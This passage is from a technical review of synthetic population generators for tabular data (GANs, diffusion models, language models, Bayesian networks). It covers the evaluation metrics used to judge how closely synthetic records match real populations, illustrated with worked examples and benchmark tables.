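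Once $z$ is fixed, these models draw each attribute separately. If some $z$ gives a 50% chance of being a child and a 50% chance of having a driving licence, a quarter of the people drawn from it will be children with licences. The model can avoid this only by learning values of $z$ that sharply separate children from adults.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no formula for the probability of a record. It trains a generator network $G$, which turns random numbers into records, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a record is real:

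$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

With a perfect discriminator and unlimited data, the minimum is reached when the synthetic and real distributions are the same. In practice the balance between the two networks is unstable, and the generator may end up producing only some kinds of people, a failure called mode collapse. CTGAN uses a more stable version called the Wasserstein loss, in which a critic $C$ gives each record a score instead of a probability. The critic minimises

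$$\mathbb E_z\big[C(G(z))\big]-\mathbb E_x\big[C(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big[(\lVert\nabla C(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big]$$

and the generator tries to raise the scores of its own records. The last term, computed at points $\hat x$ between real and synthetic records, stops the scores from changing too steeply.

CTGAN prepares each numerical attribute by fitting a mixture of bell curves to it. It then records each value $c$ by the curve it belongs to, which has centre $\eta$ and standard deviation $\phi$, and by its position within that curve, $\alpha=(c-\eta)/4\phi$. When Xu and colleagues replaced this step with ordinary scaling, performance on their real classification datasets fell by 25.7 percentage points.

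The same kind of person who came out of the Bayesian network would pass through CTGAN as follows:

1. The program picks a categorical attribute, here job, and draws a value for it from the real frequencies, here "manual". During training it picks rare values more often than this.
2. The generator receives a list of random numbers, together with a list of zeros that has a single 1 marking "manual". It passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each.
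3. For age, the output selects a curve centred on 45 with a standard deviation of 10, and a position of −0.05. This means 45 − 0.05 × 4 × 10 = 43 years.
4. For income, it selects a curve centred on 30,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000, and a position of 0.05, which gives 31,000.
5. For job and car, it gives nearly all the weight to "manual" and "yes". An extra penalty during training makes the job agree with the one requested.

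During training, the critic then scores this person in a bundle with nine others, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. If the generator produced well-paid manual workers too often, the critic's scores for them would fall, and the generator's weights would shift to make them rarer. After training, only the generator is needed.

A GAN generates all four attributes in a single pass, so nobody has to decide which links to leave out. But the 7% that the Bayesian network gave directly has to be estimated by generating many people and counting. The loss also doesn't require any marginal to match exactly, so a GAN can get even the share of car owners wrong.

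### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to repair damaged records. For numbers, the training program mixes a real record $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and a neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

As the step $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, leaving only noise. TabDDPM, the model used in most comparisons, adds noise to categories by replacing them with random ones, and trains the network to predict the less noisy version. To generate a person, it starts from a random record and removes a little noise at a time. Each step uses the whole record, so a random "car: yes" can change to "car: no" as the age moves towards 12.

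The method assumes little about the joint distribution, but it is slow because it runs the network many times for each person. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the method to household travel data, lists speed first among the things to improve.

Categories don't fit well into a diffusion process built for continuous noise, and newer models differ mostly in how they handle this. According to *TabFORGE* (2026), TabSyn runs the diffusion on the latent variables of a VAE, and CDTD represents each category by a learned list of numbers. The choice of loss can also matter a great deal. *DiffLTM* (2026) tests variants of a diffusion model on large tables from the American Community Survey. On a labour table, changing from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, raised the score for associations between pairs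 of attributes from 87.4% to 96.9%. On a table about public health coverage, the same change raised the score only from 97.8% to 99.4%.

Jutras-Dubé, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion for Travel Diaries Synthesis*, hide values instead of adding noise to them. Their records are whole households with all their vehicles, members and trips. If $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a value is still visible at time $t$, and $z_t$ is the partly hidden record, the loss is

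$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{-\alpha_t'}{1-\alpha_t}\sum_{\ell\text{ hidden}}-\log p_\theta\big(x^{(\ell)}\mid z_t\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha_t'$ is the rate at which $\alpha_t$ changes. Generation starts with everything hidden. The model first draws the numbers of vehicles, people and trips, and then fills in exactly that many entries, so a household of two can't have three members. It also can't list a traveller as their own companion. These guarantees cover the structure of the diary and the values allowed in each position. The model must still learn from the data that children don't drive.

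### Language models that write rows as text

A language model can learn a table if each row is written as a sentence, such as "Age is 43, job is manual, income is 31000, car is yes". *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) describes GReaT, a method that further trains an existing language model on such sentences, then uses it to generate new ones. Training minimises $-\sum_k\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$, where $w_k$ is the $k$-th piece of text. This formula uses the same chain of conditional probabilities as synthpop, but applies it to pieces of text instead of whole attributes. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues mention a version by Lim and colleagues that takes the order of the attributes from a Bayesian network.

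A language model may already associate jobs with typical incomes from its earlier training, which could help when records are scarce. But it writes numbers as text, where 30999 and 31000 look quite different despite being almost equal. This approach still requires real records, unlike asking a chatbot to invent people.

### Small samples

CTGAN and TVAE did well on large files in an early benchmark by Xu and colleagues, where the real classification datasets had between 23,000 and 481,000 training records. Classifiers trained on synthetic data and tested on real records had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.519 when the data came from TVAE, 0.469 when it came from CTGAN and 0.382 when it came from the better of two Bayesian networks. Classifiers trained on real data averaged 0.743.

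Simpler methods often work better on smaller files. *Utility-based Analysis of Statistical Approaches and Deep Learning Models* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025) compared synthpop, a copula, CTGAN, TVAE, a small language model and other methods on simulated files of 500, 5,000 and 10,000 records and three medical files of 569, 768 and 13,393. Synthpop did best overall. TVAE came close when trained for 10,000 passes through the data, but the deep models did surprisingly poorly at settings nearer the usual defaults. The language model underestimated many correlations and took hours on two powerful graphics processors, while the statistical methods took seconds or minutes.

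The copula did well on the simulated files, but their ten attributes came from a normal distribution with fixed correlations, which is what a Gaussian copula assumes. On the largest medical file, which contains whole-number counts of sit-ups, it failed to learn how the outcome depended on the other attributes. Synthpop handled both kinds of data, so it is a sensible first choice for data on a few hundred to ten thousand people. Miletic and Sariyar warn that its trees can become too slow with more than about 30 attributes. They did not test diffusion models.

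*Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared seven generators, including TabDDPM but not trees or Bayesian networks. The study trained each generator on 200 to 20,000 records from each of eight datasets and tuned each one with a similar number of trials. The table gives results for Adult, a standard extract of US census data. The score measures how well models trained on the synthetic data classify real people, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

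| Generator | 200 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.488 | 0.496 | 0.510 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.668 | 0.740 | 0.792 |
| CTGAN | 0.536 | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| TVAE | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| TabDDPM | 0.834 | 0.866 | 0.888 |
| SMOTE (unconditional) | 0.841 | 0.875 | 0.899 |
| Real records | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.909 |

The best simple method beat all three deep models in 40 of 49 combinations of dataset and sample size. It won in 62% of datasets at the three smallest sizes and in all of them with 2,000 or more records. Shrivastava had expected the opposite pattern, with its advantage greatest in small samples. The gap between the top two methods was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

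This is weaker support for statistical models than it sounds, because the winner was nearly always a version of SMOTE, which creates a new record between two similar real ones without fitting a joint distribution. The Gaussian copula, the only baseline that modelled associations, scored lower than TVAE on every dataset at every size. Keeping synthetic records close to real ones helps a classifier but may expose the people in the real data. TabDDPM may have a similar problem. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct real records, found that TabDDPM's output tended to be the most vulnerable.

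### Many attributes

Borysov and colleagues varied the number of attributes instead of the number of people. They trained each generator on about 29,000 Danes and compared the result with about 117,000 other Danes. The table gives the error for combinations of three attributes, with numerical values grouped into bands. The error is on the same scale as in the Maryland results.

| Generator | 4 attributes | 21 attributes | 47 attributes |
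|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1.098 | 1.438 | 1.578 |
| Tree-shaped Bayesian network | 0.204 | 0.552 | 1.272 |
| Best-scoring Bayesian network | 0.157 | 0.729 | not finished |
| VAE | 0.309 | 0.497 | 0.989 |
| Training sample itself | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.091 |

With four attributes, both networks had much lower errors than the VAE. With 21, finding the best-scoring network took almost 24 hours, while the VAE trained in about ten minutes and had a slightly lower error than either network. With 47, the search for the best-scoring network had not finished after 24 hours, and the tree-shaped network could not represent enough of the associations. The VAE was clearly more accurate, but its error was only about 40% of the way from that of independent draws down to that of the training sample. It also matched single attributes less well than the tree-shaped network did, with an error of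 0.155 compared with 0.113.

A Bayesian network is a good choice for a few categorical attributes, especially if planners want to inspect the links between them. Deep models become more useful as the number of attributes grows, provided there are enough records. Masked diffusion is also well suited to records of varying length and to filling in partly completed ones. In tests by Jutras-Dubé and colleagues on a Baltimore travel survey, it reproduced total travel by mode, purpose and time of day better than the other trained generators tested.

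### Differences within a family

The choice of family often matters less than these comparisons suggest. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) compared its own model with eight other generators on an existing benchmark of eleven datasets, and found only slight differences for many combinations of dataset and score. Some tests also favour one family by design. Ullah (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Fidelity Metric Variability in Synthetic Tabular Data*, found that a Gaussian copula generally matched the categorical columns of two datasets well at sample sizes from 500 to 10,000. But the thesis compared only single columns, and a copula takes the distribution of each column directly from the data.

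Two generators of the same family can also perform very differently. Qin, Ling and colleagues (*SemaPop*, 2026) trained generators on 50,873 people from a synthetic population of Sweden and compared the results with a reference set of about two million others. The error for pairs of attributes was between 0.055 and 0.068 for every model, but precision varied far more. Precision here is the share of generated people whose exact combination of attributes occurs in the reference set. It was 3.8% for CTGAN, 4.6% for a Bayesian network, 6.7% for TVAE, 18.7% for TabDDPM and 52.0% for a plain Wasserstein GAN. Their own GAN, which also uses written descriptions of people, reached 74.0%.

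Qin and colleagues attribute the gap partly to adversarial training. But CTGAN, which had the lowest precision, is also a GAN and uses the same Wasserstein loss as the plain version that reached 52.0%. The difference between those two must come from how they prepare the data, how they train or how well their settings suit this dataset. The reference population also came from a model, so the experiment tests how well each generator reproduces simulated Swedes, who may be easier or harder to reproduce than real ones.

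## Measuring how closely synthetic data matches the population

In the comparison on Swedish data, every generator had nearly the same error for pairs of attributes, but their precision varied widely. This is possible because a generator can match the population on every pair of attributes and still produce combinations of attributes that no real person has.

### An error that pairs of attributes don't show

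Suppose a river divides a town, and three yes/no attributes record whether each of 800 commuters lives north of the river, works north of it, and crosses it on the way to work. Commuters cross exactly when they live and work on different sides, so only four of the eight cells, or combinations of answers, are occupied. Each of those four holds 200 people, but a generator puts 100 people in every cell.

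| Lives north | Works north | Crosses | Real people | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 200 | 100 |
| yes | no | yes | 200 | 100 |
| no | yes | yes | 200 | 100 |
| no | no | no | 200 | 100 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 100 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 100 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 100 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 100 |

In both populations, 400 people have each attribute, and 200 people fall into each of the four combinations of any two attributes, so every pair looks independent. All the one-way and two-way tables match exactly, but half of the synthetic commuters are impossible. They either cross the river to reach a workplace on their own side or get to the other side without crossing. A Gaussian copula or a tree-shaped Bayesian network would produce this synthetic population even with unlimited training data.

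### Distances between tables

Let $p_j$ be the share of the reference population in cell $j$, $q_j$ the synthetic share, and $M$ the number of cells. The total variation distance is

$$D_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{M}|p_j-q_j|$$

The total variation distance is the share of synthetic people who would have to change cells for the synthetic distribution to match the population's. It is 0.5 for the commuters.

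Transport researchers mostly use the standardised root mean square error (SRMSE), $\sqrt{M\sum_j(p_j-q_j)^2}$, which is the error in the Maryland and Danish tables above. *Composite Travel Generative Adversarial Networks for Tabular and Sequential Population Synthesis* (2020) gives it as the root mean square error divided by the average cell share. Another common measure is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

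$$H=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\big)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance is more sensitive to small groups than the other two distances. Losing a group that makes up 1% of the population adds about 200 times as much to $H^2$ as shrinking a group from 50% to 49%, while the other two weight those errors equally.

None of them can detect the impossible commuters from single attributes or pairs:

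| Measure | Single attributes | Pairs | All three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SRMSE | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

SRMSE also depends heavily on the size of the table. If a perfect generator produces $n$ people, chance alone gives an SRMSE of roughly $\sqrt{M/n}$ when no cell holds a large share of the population. For 1,000 people and the 14,400 cells of the first section, that is 3.8, so scores from tables of different sizes are not comparable.

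Researchers also use different formulas. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) divides each cell's error by its reference share and leaves out cells that are empty in the reference. This version would give the commuters 0.5 instead of 1. The 400 impossible people would affect the score only because they leave too few people in the other cells.

Comparing all attributes at once is rarely possible. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, work with ten attributes from a survey, which make over 14 million cells. Only 0.04% of these would contain anyone, real or synthetic. Evaluators therefore usually take every set $S$ of $k$ attributes, compare the two tables for that set, and average the distances:

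$$E_k=\binom{d}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k}D_{TV}(p_S,q_S)$$

This average over $k$-way marginals misses any error that appears only when more than $k$ attributes are combined. It can also hide a large error in a single marginal, so the worst marginals matter as much as the average. A file with 20 attributes has 1,140 sets of three. If one set were as wrong as the one in the commuter example and the others were perfect, the average error would be 0.0004.

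The choice of distance measure matters less. Raab and colleagues computed a range of measures for all 120 three-way tables from one synthesis and found correlations above 0.9 between nearly all the measures. The exception was a likelihood ratio that skips any cell that is empty in either the original or the synthetic data, which makes it weak for large tables with few people in them.

### Classifier tests and the propensity score

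An evaluator can avoid building huge tables by mixing real and synthetic records and training a classifier to separate them. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+D_{TV})/2$. For the commuters this is 75%, reached by labelling the impossible people synthetic and everyone else real. A trained classifier may do worse, so an accuracy near 50% can mean that the synthetic data closely matches the real data or that the classifier is weak.

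The propensity score mean squared error (pMSE) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final answers. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, define it as

$$\text{pMSE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-c)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of records in the mixture, $\hat p_i$ is the estimated probability that record $i$ is synthetic, and $c$ is the share that really are synthetic, usually one half. With equal numbers, the score runs from 0, when the model can't separate the records at all, to 0.25, when it separates them perfectly.

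The result depends on the model. A logistic regression that includes the three commuter attributes and all their pairwise interactions would give everyone a 0.5 probability of being synthetic, so the pMSE would be 0. Adding the three-way interaction changes the probability to 1/3 for possible commuters and 1 for impossible ones, which raises the pMSE to 0.083. Even a decision tree could miss the difference, because it chooses one split at a time and no first split separates real from synthetic commuters even partly. Snoke and colleagues warn that when a tree makes no splits, its pMSE of 0 more likely reflects bad settings than perfect data.

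Even good synthetic data differs from the original by chance, so Snoke and colleagues worked out the pMSE to expect when the synthesis model is correct. For a logistic regression with $k$ parameters and equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the expected value is $(k-1)/8N$, where $N$ is the combined number of records. Dividing the observed pMSE by this value gives a ratio that should be close to 1. They tested the ratio on simulated files of 5,000 records with ten normally distributed variables. Correct synthesis gave ratios of about 1. Drawing the variables independently gave a ratio of 20.8 when the true correlations were 0.1, and 157.5 when they were 0.9.

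Raab and colleagues suggest aiming for ratios below 10, and preferably below 3. These thresholds are stricter for larger files, because the expected value shrinks as $N$ grows. The commuter data has a ratio of about 150, and a file with ten times as many commuters and the same error would have a ratio of about 1,500.

The ratio is most useful for finding out what went wrong. In one of their syntheses, the median ratio over all pairs of attributes was 1.95, but the ratio for sex and body weight was 30.95 because the generator had produced too many missing values for weight. Generating weight earlier in the chain of attributes reduced the ratio for weight alone from 52.7 to 0.3. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) analyses the classifier itself to find which attributes, or combinations of attributes in a single record, reveal that the record is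 synthetic.

Some errors are noticed only when someone who knows the subject looks at the data. Raab and colleagues synthesised the dates on which schools had excluded children. The real dates were nearly all weekdays, but the synthetic ones included weekends.

### Precision, coverage and authenticity

Precision and coverage separate two kinds of error that a single distance combines. The synthetic commuters have a precision of 50%, because half of them match a kind found in the population, and a coverage of 100%, because every real kind appears among them. But neither measures whether the kinds appear in the right proportions. A generator that put 770 people in one of the four possible cells and 10 in each of the other three would have 100% precision and coverage, but its total variation distance would be 0.71, worse than the first generator's.

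Counting exact matches also fails for attributes such as income, where two people rarely have the same value. A common solution is to draw a ball around each real person that reaches to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, and to accept any synthetic person who falls inside at least one ball. But an unusual person far from everyone else gets a very large ball, which accepts almost any synthetic person nearby.

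Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, addressed both problems by grading how typical each person is. Let $S_r^{\alpha}$ be the smallest region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the real people, and $S_g^{\beta}$ the smallest that contains a share $\beta$ of the synthetic people. Then

$$P_\alpha=\Pr(\text{synthetic person}\in S_r^{\alpha}),\qquad R_\beta=\Pr(\text{real person}\in S_g^{\beta})$$

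are called alpha-precision and beta-recall. In good data, 90% of synthetic people fall in the region that holds the most typical 90% of real people, and the same is true for every other share. Alaa and colleagues prove that $P_\alpha=\alpha$ and $R_\beta=\beta$ for all shares only if the two distributions are identical. They summarise the first curve as $1-2\int_0^1|P_\alpha-\alpha|\,d\alpha$, where 1 is perfect, and the second in the same way.

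The proof assumes that the regions are known, but in practice a program has to estimate them. For alpha-precision, it trains a neural network to pack the real records into a sphere, then measures how typical a record is by its distance from the centre. This could fail for the eight kinds of commuter. With their original values of 0 and 1, all eight are equally far from the centre, so no sphere around it contains the possible kinds without the impossible ones. The network would have to learn to separate the two groups using only the real records.

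Authenticity, the third measure, is the share of synthetic records that are not copies. A synthetic record counts as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training record than that training record is to any other. Alaa and colleagues applied this measure to the entries in a 2020 competition to synthesise intensive-care data. The winning entry, which only added random noise to the real records, did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic.

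### The training sample is not the population

All these measures need a reference distribution. The training sample is the easiest to use, but a generator that returned it unchanged would match it perfectly. Borysov and colleagues found that one established method, Gibbs sampling, essentially did this. It redraws one attribute at a time using that attribute's probabilities given all the others, which they estimated by counting records. Like IPF, resampling can't represent groups that the sample lacks, as *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) points out.

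Suppose a population has 1,000 kinds of people, each making up 0.1% of it, and a survey interviews 1,000 people at random. On average, the sample will include about 632 of the kinds. The table gives the expected total variation distance for two generators, one that copies the sample and one that has learned the population's true shares. The held-out sample is another 1,000 people whose data neither generator has used.

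| Generator | Distance from training sample | Distance from held-out sample | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the training sample | 0 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Has the true shares | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

Comparing the copy and the true distribution with the training sample would make the copy look perfect and the true distribution look poor. Comparing them with the held-out sample correctly ranks the true distribution above the copy, although even the true distribution doesn't score 0, because the held-out people are only a sample too. It helps to report the training sample's distance from the held-out records, as the table of Danish results does.

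Classifier tests need held-out data for the same reason. If the real half of the mixture is the generator's training sample, the classifier cannot detect copied records. Kapar and colleagues therefore recommend setting real records aside before training the generator. The classifier also needs separate records for training and testing, or it may memorise which ones are real. *XGenBoost* (2026) uses a third set to choose the classifier's settings over 32 trials.

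Held-out records from the same survey still share its non-response and recording errors, and its date. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* compared synthetic populations with data from later years and found that the populations became less accurate over time.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

Agencies and researchers often want a general score because they don't know what analyses people will run on the data. *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods* (El Emam, 2022) tested whether six such scores could pick the best generator for one common task, predicting a patient's outcome with logistic regression. The study used 30 health datasets of 87 to 44,842 patients and made 20 synthetic files from each dataset with each of three generators: a Bayesian network with differential privacy (which adds noise to protect individuals), a conditional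 GAN, and a sequence of decision trees.

El Emam used each score to rank the three generators on every dataset, then compared that ranking with one based on how much the regression's accuracy changed when synthetic records replaced real ones. The table gives a statistic that would average 360 if the scores ranked the generators at random and reach 420 if they always ranked them correctly. One column measures the regression's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, and the other by the area under the precision-recall curve.

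| Score | ROC curve | Precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | 398 | 409 |
| Cluster analysis | 396 | 405 |
| Classifier error on new records | 396 | 397 |
| Wasserstein distance | 392 | 403 |
| pMSE | 390 | 394 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 384 | 392 |

All six measures did better than chance, and combining their rankings gave no clear improvement over the best one. El Emam recommends the Hellinger distance, but it did only very slightly better than cluster analysis, which checks whether groups of similar records contain the expected share of real ones. This version of the Hellinger distance compares Gaussian copulas fitted to each file, rather than the cells themselves, so it reflects only the marginals and the correlations between pairs. The impossible commuters would get a perfect score. The task was unlikely to expose that weakness, because logistic regression usually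 adds up the effects of separate attributes.

A later experiment by Florean, Forsman and Herold, in *On Population Fidelity as an Estimator for the Utility of Synthetic Training*, was less encouraging. They produced 50 synthetic files of varying quality from each of five datasets by training generators for between 10 and 1,500 passes through the data. They compared nine scores with the performance of classifiers trained on those files. Cluster analysis was again among the most consistent, but no score consistently had more than a moderate correlation with performance, and the correlations varied considerably between datasets. Florean and colleagues conclude that the scores can't reliably estimate how useful a file will be, though they may show which of several files made from the same original is best.

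The two studies are compatible, because a score can help choose between generators for one dataset without showing whether the best one is good enough.

### The case against the current metrics

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that every current metric for precision and coverage (which they call "fidelity" and "diversity") is flawed. Two of the three researchers had helped develop alpha-precision and beta-recall. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added new ones, and turned them into simple tests on artificial data for which the right answer is known. They then applied 30 pass-or-fail criteria to six pairs of metrics.

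Density, the best precision metric, passed 18 of the 30 tests. It counts how many of the balls drawn around real people contain each synthetic person. The best coverage metrics passed 13. Alpha-precision passed 11 and beta-recall passed 9.

Several of the failures matter for population data. All 12 metrics failed a test in which the real and synthetic data differed completely in one attribute and were identical in many others. Most of the metrics use ordinary geometric distance, so the matching attributes hide the one that is wrong. In another test, the real data had two separate clusters and the synthetic data had one broad cluster covering both. None of the coverage metrics passed the main criterion. All the metrics also changed with the number of records, many of them even at around 10,000, so a decision about how to handle missing values could affect a score by changing that number.

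Absolute scores are especially hard to interpret. In several tests with 64 attributes, the best achievable alpha-precision was around 0.5, a value that indicated bad data when there were fewer attributes. Räisä and colleagues therefore advise against using any of these metrics to judge a generator on its own rather than in comparison with another.

They also respond to likely objections. To the objection that the tests are too artificial, they reply that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. Some of the tests may be irrelevant to a given use, but every metric failed so many that it would still do poorly if a few were removed. And a metric can be useful without being perfect, as long as its users know when it fails. The first answer is convincing for numerical data. But most of the tests use continuous distributions such as bell curves, so the results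 give little direct evidence about census-like tables of categories, for which the distances between cells are available.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, accept the criticism and propose two new metrics. Their main change is to limit how much any one record can contribute. In their example, two of three synthetic points fall into so many balls that they score 1.5 each, while the third is far from all the real data and scores 0. The average density is 1, which is supposed to be perfect. Capping each point's score at 1 reduces the average to 2/3, which is correct.

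The cap also matters for categorical data. Each real commuter has 199 exact duplicates, so with $k=5$ every ball shrinks to a single point. If the program counts records at that point as inside the ball, ordinary density is 20, while clipped density is 0.5, which is the true precision.

Salvy and colleagues also adjust both metrics so that a score of 0.4 means the data is as good as a mixture of 40% real records and 60% bad ones. They report that the metrics do well on the tests by Räisä and colleagues. This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of absolute scores. But most of their experiments use images, which a neural network first converts into a form where distances are meaningful. There is no standard way to do this for tables of people. The new metrics also don't detect copying.

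### Medical records that match but mislead

Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, tested whether synthetic medical records that look right statistically also lead to the right clinical conclusions. They cite a review which found that over 80% of studies of synthetic health data rely mainly on statistical similarity and predictive performance. Their data describes 50,000 simulated Australian adults, about 4% of whom have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. The simulation uses known causes and effects, so the relationships in the synthetic records can be checked against the correct ones. They trained two GANs, a diffusion model and a model that fills in hidden values on this data.

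All four models reproduced the overall distributions of single attributes reasonably well, although the diffusion and fill-in models produced too little variation in measurements such as blood pressure. Errors in disease rates were larger within groups defined by neighbourhood disadvantage.

The team then fitted a cardiovascular risk model to each synthetic file and tested its predictions on the original records. If the predictions are well calibrated, plotting observed risk against predicted risk gives a slope of 1. The table shows how far the slope was from 1 in each fifth of the population, so lower values are better.

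| Neighbourhood | Original records | Plain GAN | GAN with VAE | Diffusion | Fill-in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most disadvantaged fifth | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Second fifth | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Middle fifth | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Least disadvantaged fifth | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

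For the whole population, the plain GAN's slope was off by 0.048, slightly less than the 0.065 for the original records, but within each fifth it was off by 0.15 to 0.35. An evaluator who checked only the overall figure would have concluded that the synthetic records were as good as the originals. The comparison slightly favours the original records, because the model fitted to them was tested on the same people, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences in a file of 50,000.

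No generator was best at everything. The diffusion model greatly exaggerated the effects of several risk factors, while the other three mostly came close to the original effects. Kuo and colleagues also ran a program that infers which attributes directly influence which others. The network inferred from the fill-in model's data came closest to the reference network, inferred from the original records, with a median of 16 wrong, missing or reversed links, compared with 32 for the diffusion model. But even in the fill-in model's data, most of the inferred links were between attributes that were not linked in the reference network, which would mislead a researcher looking for causes.

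## Attribute combinations the sample never contained

Some of the cells that iterative proportional fitting leaves empty are sampling zeros, which are real combinations that the survey missed. Others are structural zeros, which are impossible combinations. A generator trained on individual records can fill these cells, but the sample alone isn't enough to tell which combinations are possible.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 people, 10 hold a motorcycle licence, 60 are over 75, and another 60 are under ten. Nobody in either age group has a licence. If licence holders were spread evenly over all ages, each group would contain 0.6 of them on average, so finding none is not surprising. The counts are the same for both groups, so a model that uses only those counts must give both combinations the same probability, even though some people over 75 do hold a licence and no child under ten can.

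Other attributes can help to separate the two cases. People over 75 resemble people aged 65 to 74 in income and household size, and some of that younger group have the licence, whereas children resemble no licence holders. A model that gives similar people similar probabilities will usually make elderly riders more likely than child riders, but it will rarely make child riders impossible. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) points out that smoothing a table tends to raise every empty cell above zero, which makes structural zeros hard to preserve. Leaving every empty cell at zero also fails, because random drawing empties some occupied cells as well, and the synthetic table ends up with too many zeros.

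*Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* measured how often generators make each kind of error. It trained a Wasserstein GAN and a VAE on 30,349 people from a Danish travel survey and compared their output with 14,054 other respondents. Combinations found only among the other respondents counted as sampling zeros, and those found in neither group counted as structural zeros. In 200,000 synthetic people described by two attributes, the GAN produced 20 structural zeros for every sampling zero it recovered. With seven attributes, that ratio was 140 for the GAN, about 200 for the VAE, and more than 3,000 for independent draws.

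These ratios make the generators look worse than they are. A group of 14,054 people can have at most 14,054 of the 830 million possible combinations of the seven attributes, so almost any new combination would count as structural even if thousands of Danes had it. Later studies reduce this problem by treating a large survey as the whole population and training the generator on a small random part of it.

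### The Montreal study

*Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) uses the 2018 Montreal travel survey, which has records for 162,588 people. Seven attributes, including age group, employment status and number of cars, make 27,720 possible combinations, of which 4,282 occur in the survey. A random 1% of the records, about 1,600 people, contains only 628 of those 4,282. Generators trained on this sample therefore had to recover the other 3,654 combinations without any examples of them.

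The missing combinations are mostly rare. According to the study, 78.2% of the people in the survey have one of the 628 combinations in the sample. The study also reports that 11.8% of people are missed, but this is probably a slip for 21.8%, since the two figures should add up to 100%.

Let $R$ be the set of combinations in the full survey, $S$ the set in the training sample and $G$ the set in the synthetic data, and let $U=R\setminus S$ be the unseen combinations. Let $n_R(c)$ and $n_G(c)$ be the numbers of real and synthetic people with combination $c$, and $N_G$ the total number of synthetic people. Feasibility is the share of synthetic people whose combination occurs in the survey, which is the same as precision:

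$$\text{Feasibility}=\frac{\sum_{c\in R}n_G(c)}{N_G}$$

Diversity is the share of the survey's combinations that the generator reproduces, and novelty is the same share for the unseen combinations:

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R|},\qquad \text{Novelty}=\frac{|U\cap G|}{|U|}$$

A single synthetic person is enough to count a combination as recovered, even if 500 real people have it. The count-aware versions give credit only for as many people as the generator produces, up to the real number:

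$$\text{Diversity}_w=\frac{\sum_{c\in R}\min(n_R(c),n_G(c))}{\sum_{c\in R}n_R(c)},\qquad \text{Novelty}_w=\frac{\sum_{c\in U}\min(n_R(c),n_G(c))}{\sum_{c\in U}n_R(c)}$$

If 40 real people have an unseen combination and the generator produces 10, the combination counts fully towards novelty but only 25% towards count-aware novelty. Producing 400 would earn full credit on both measures, so count-aware novelty doesn't penalise excess directly. Count-aware diversity does, because every surplus person leaves another combination one person short. When the synthetic and real populations are the same size, count-aware diversity equals one minus the total variation distance.

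### Three penalties for repetition

Abbasi and colleagues tried to counter mode collapse by adding three terms, one at a time, to the loss of a Wasserstein GAN. Each term rewards the generator $G$ for turning different random inputs $z$ into different people.

The inverse gradient penalty (IGP) compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between their inputs:

$$\mathcal L_{IGP}=-\mathbb E\left[\min\left(\frac{\lVert G(z_1)-G(z_2)\rVert}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert},\tau\right)\right]$$

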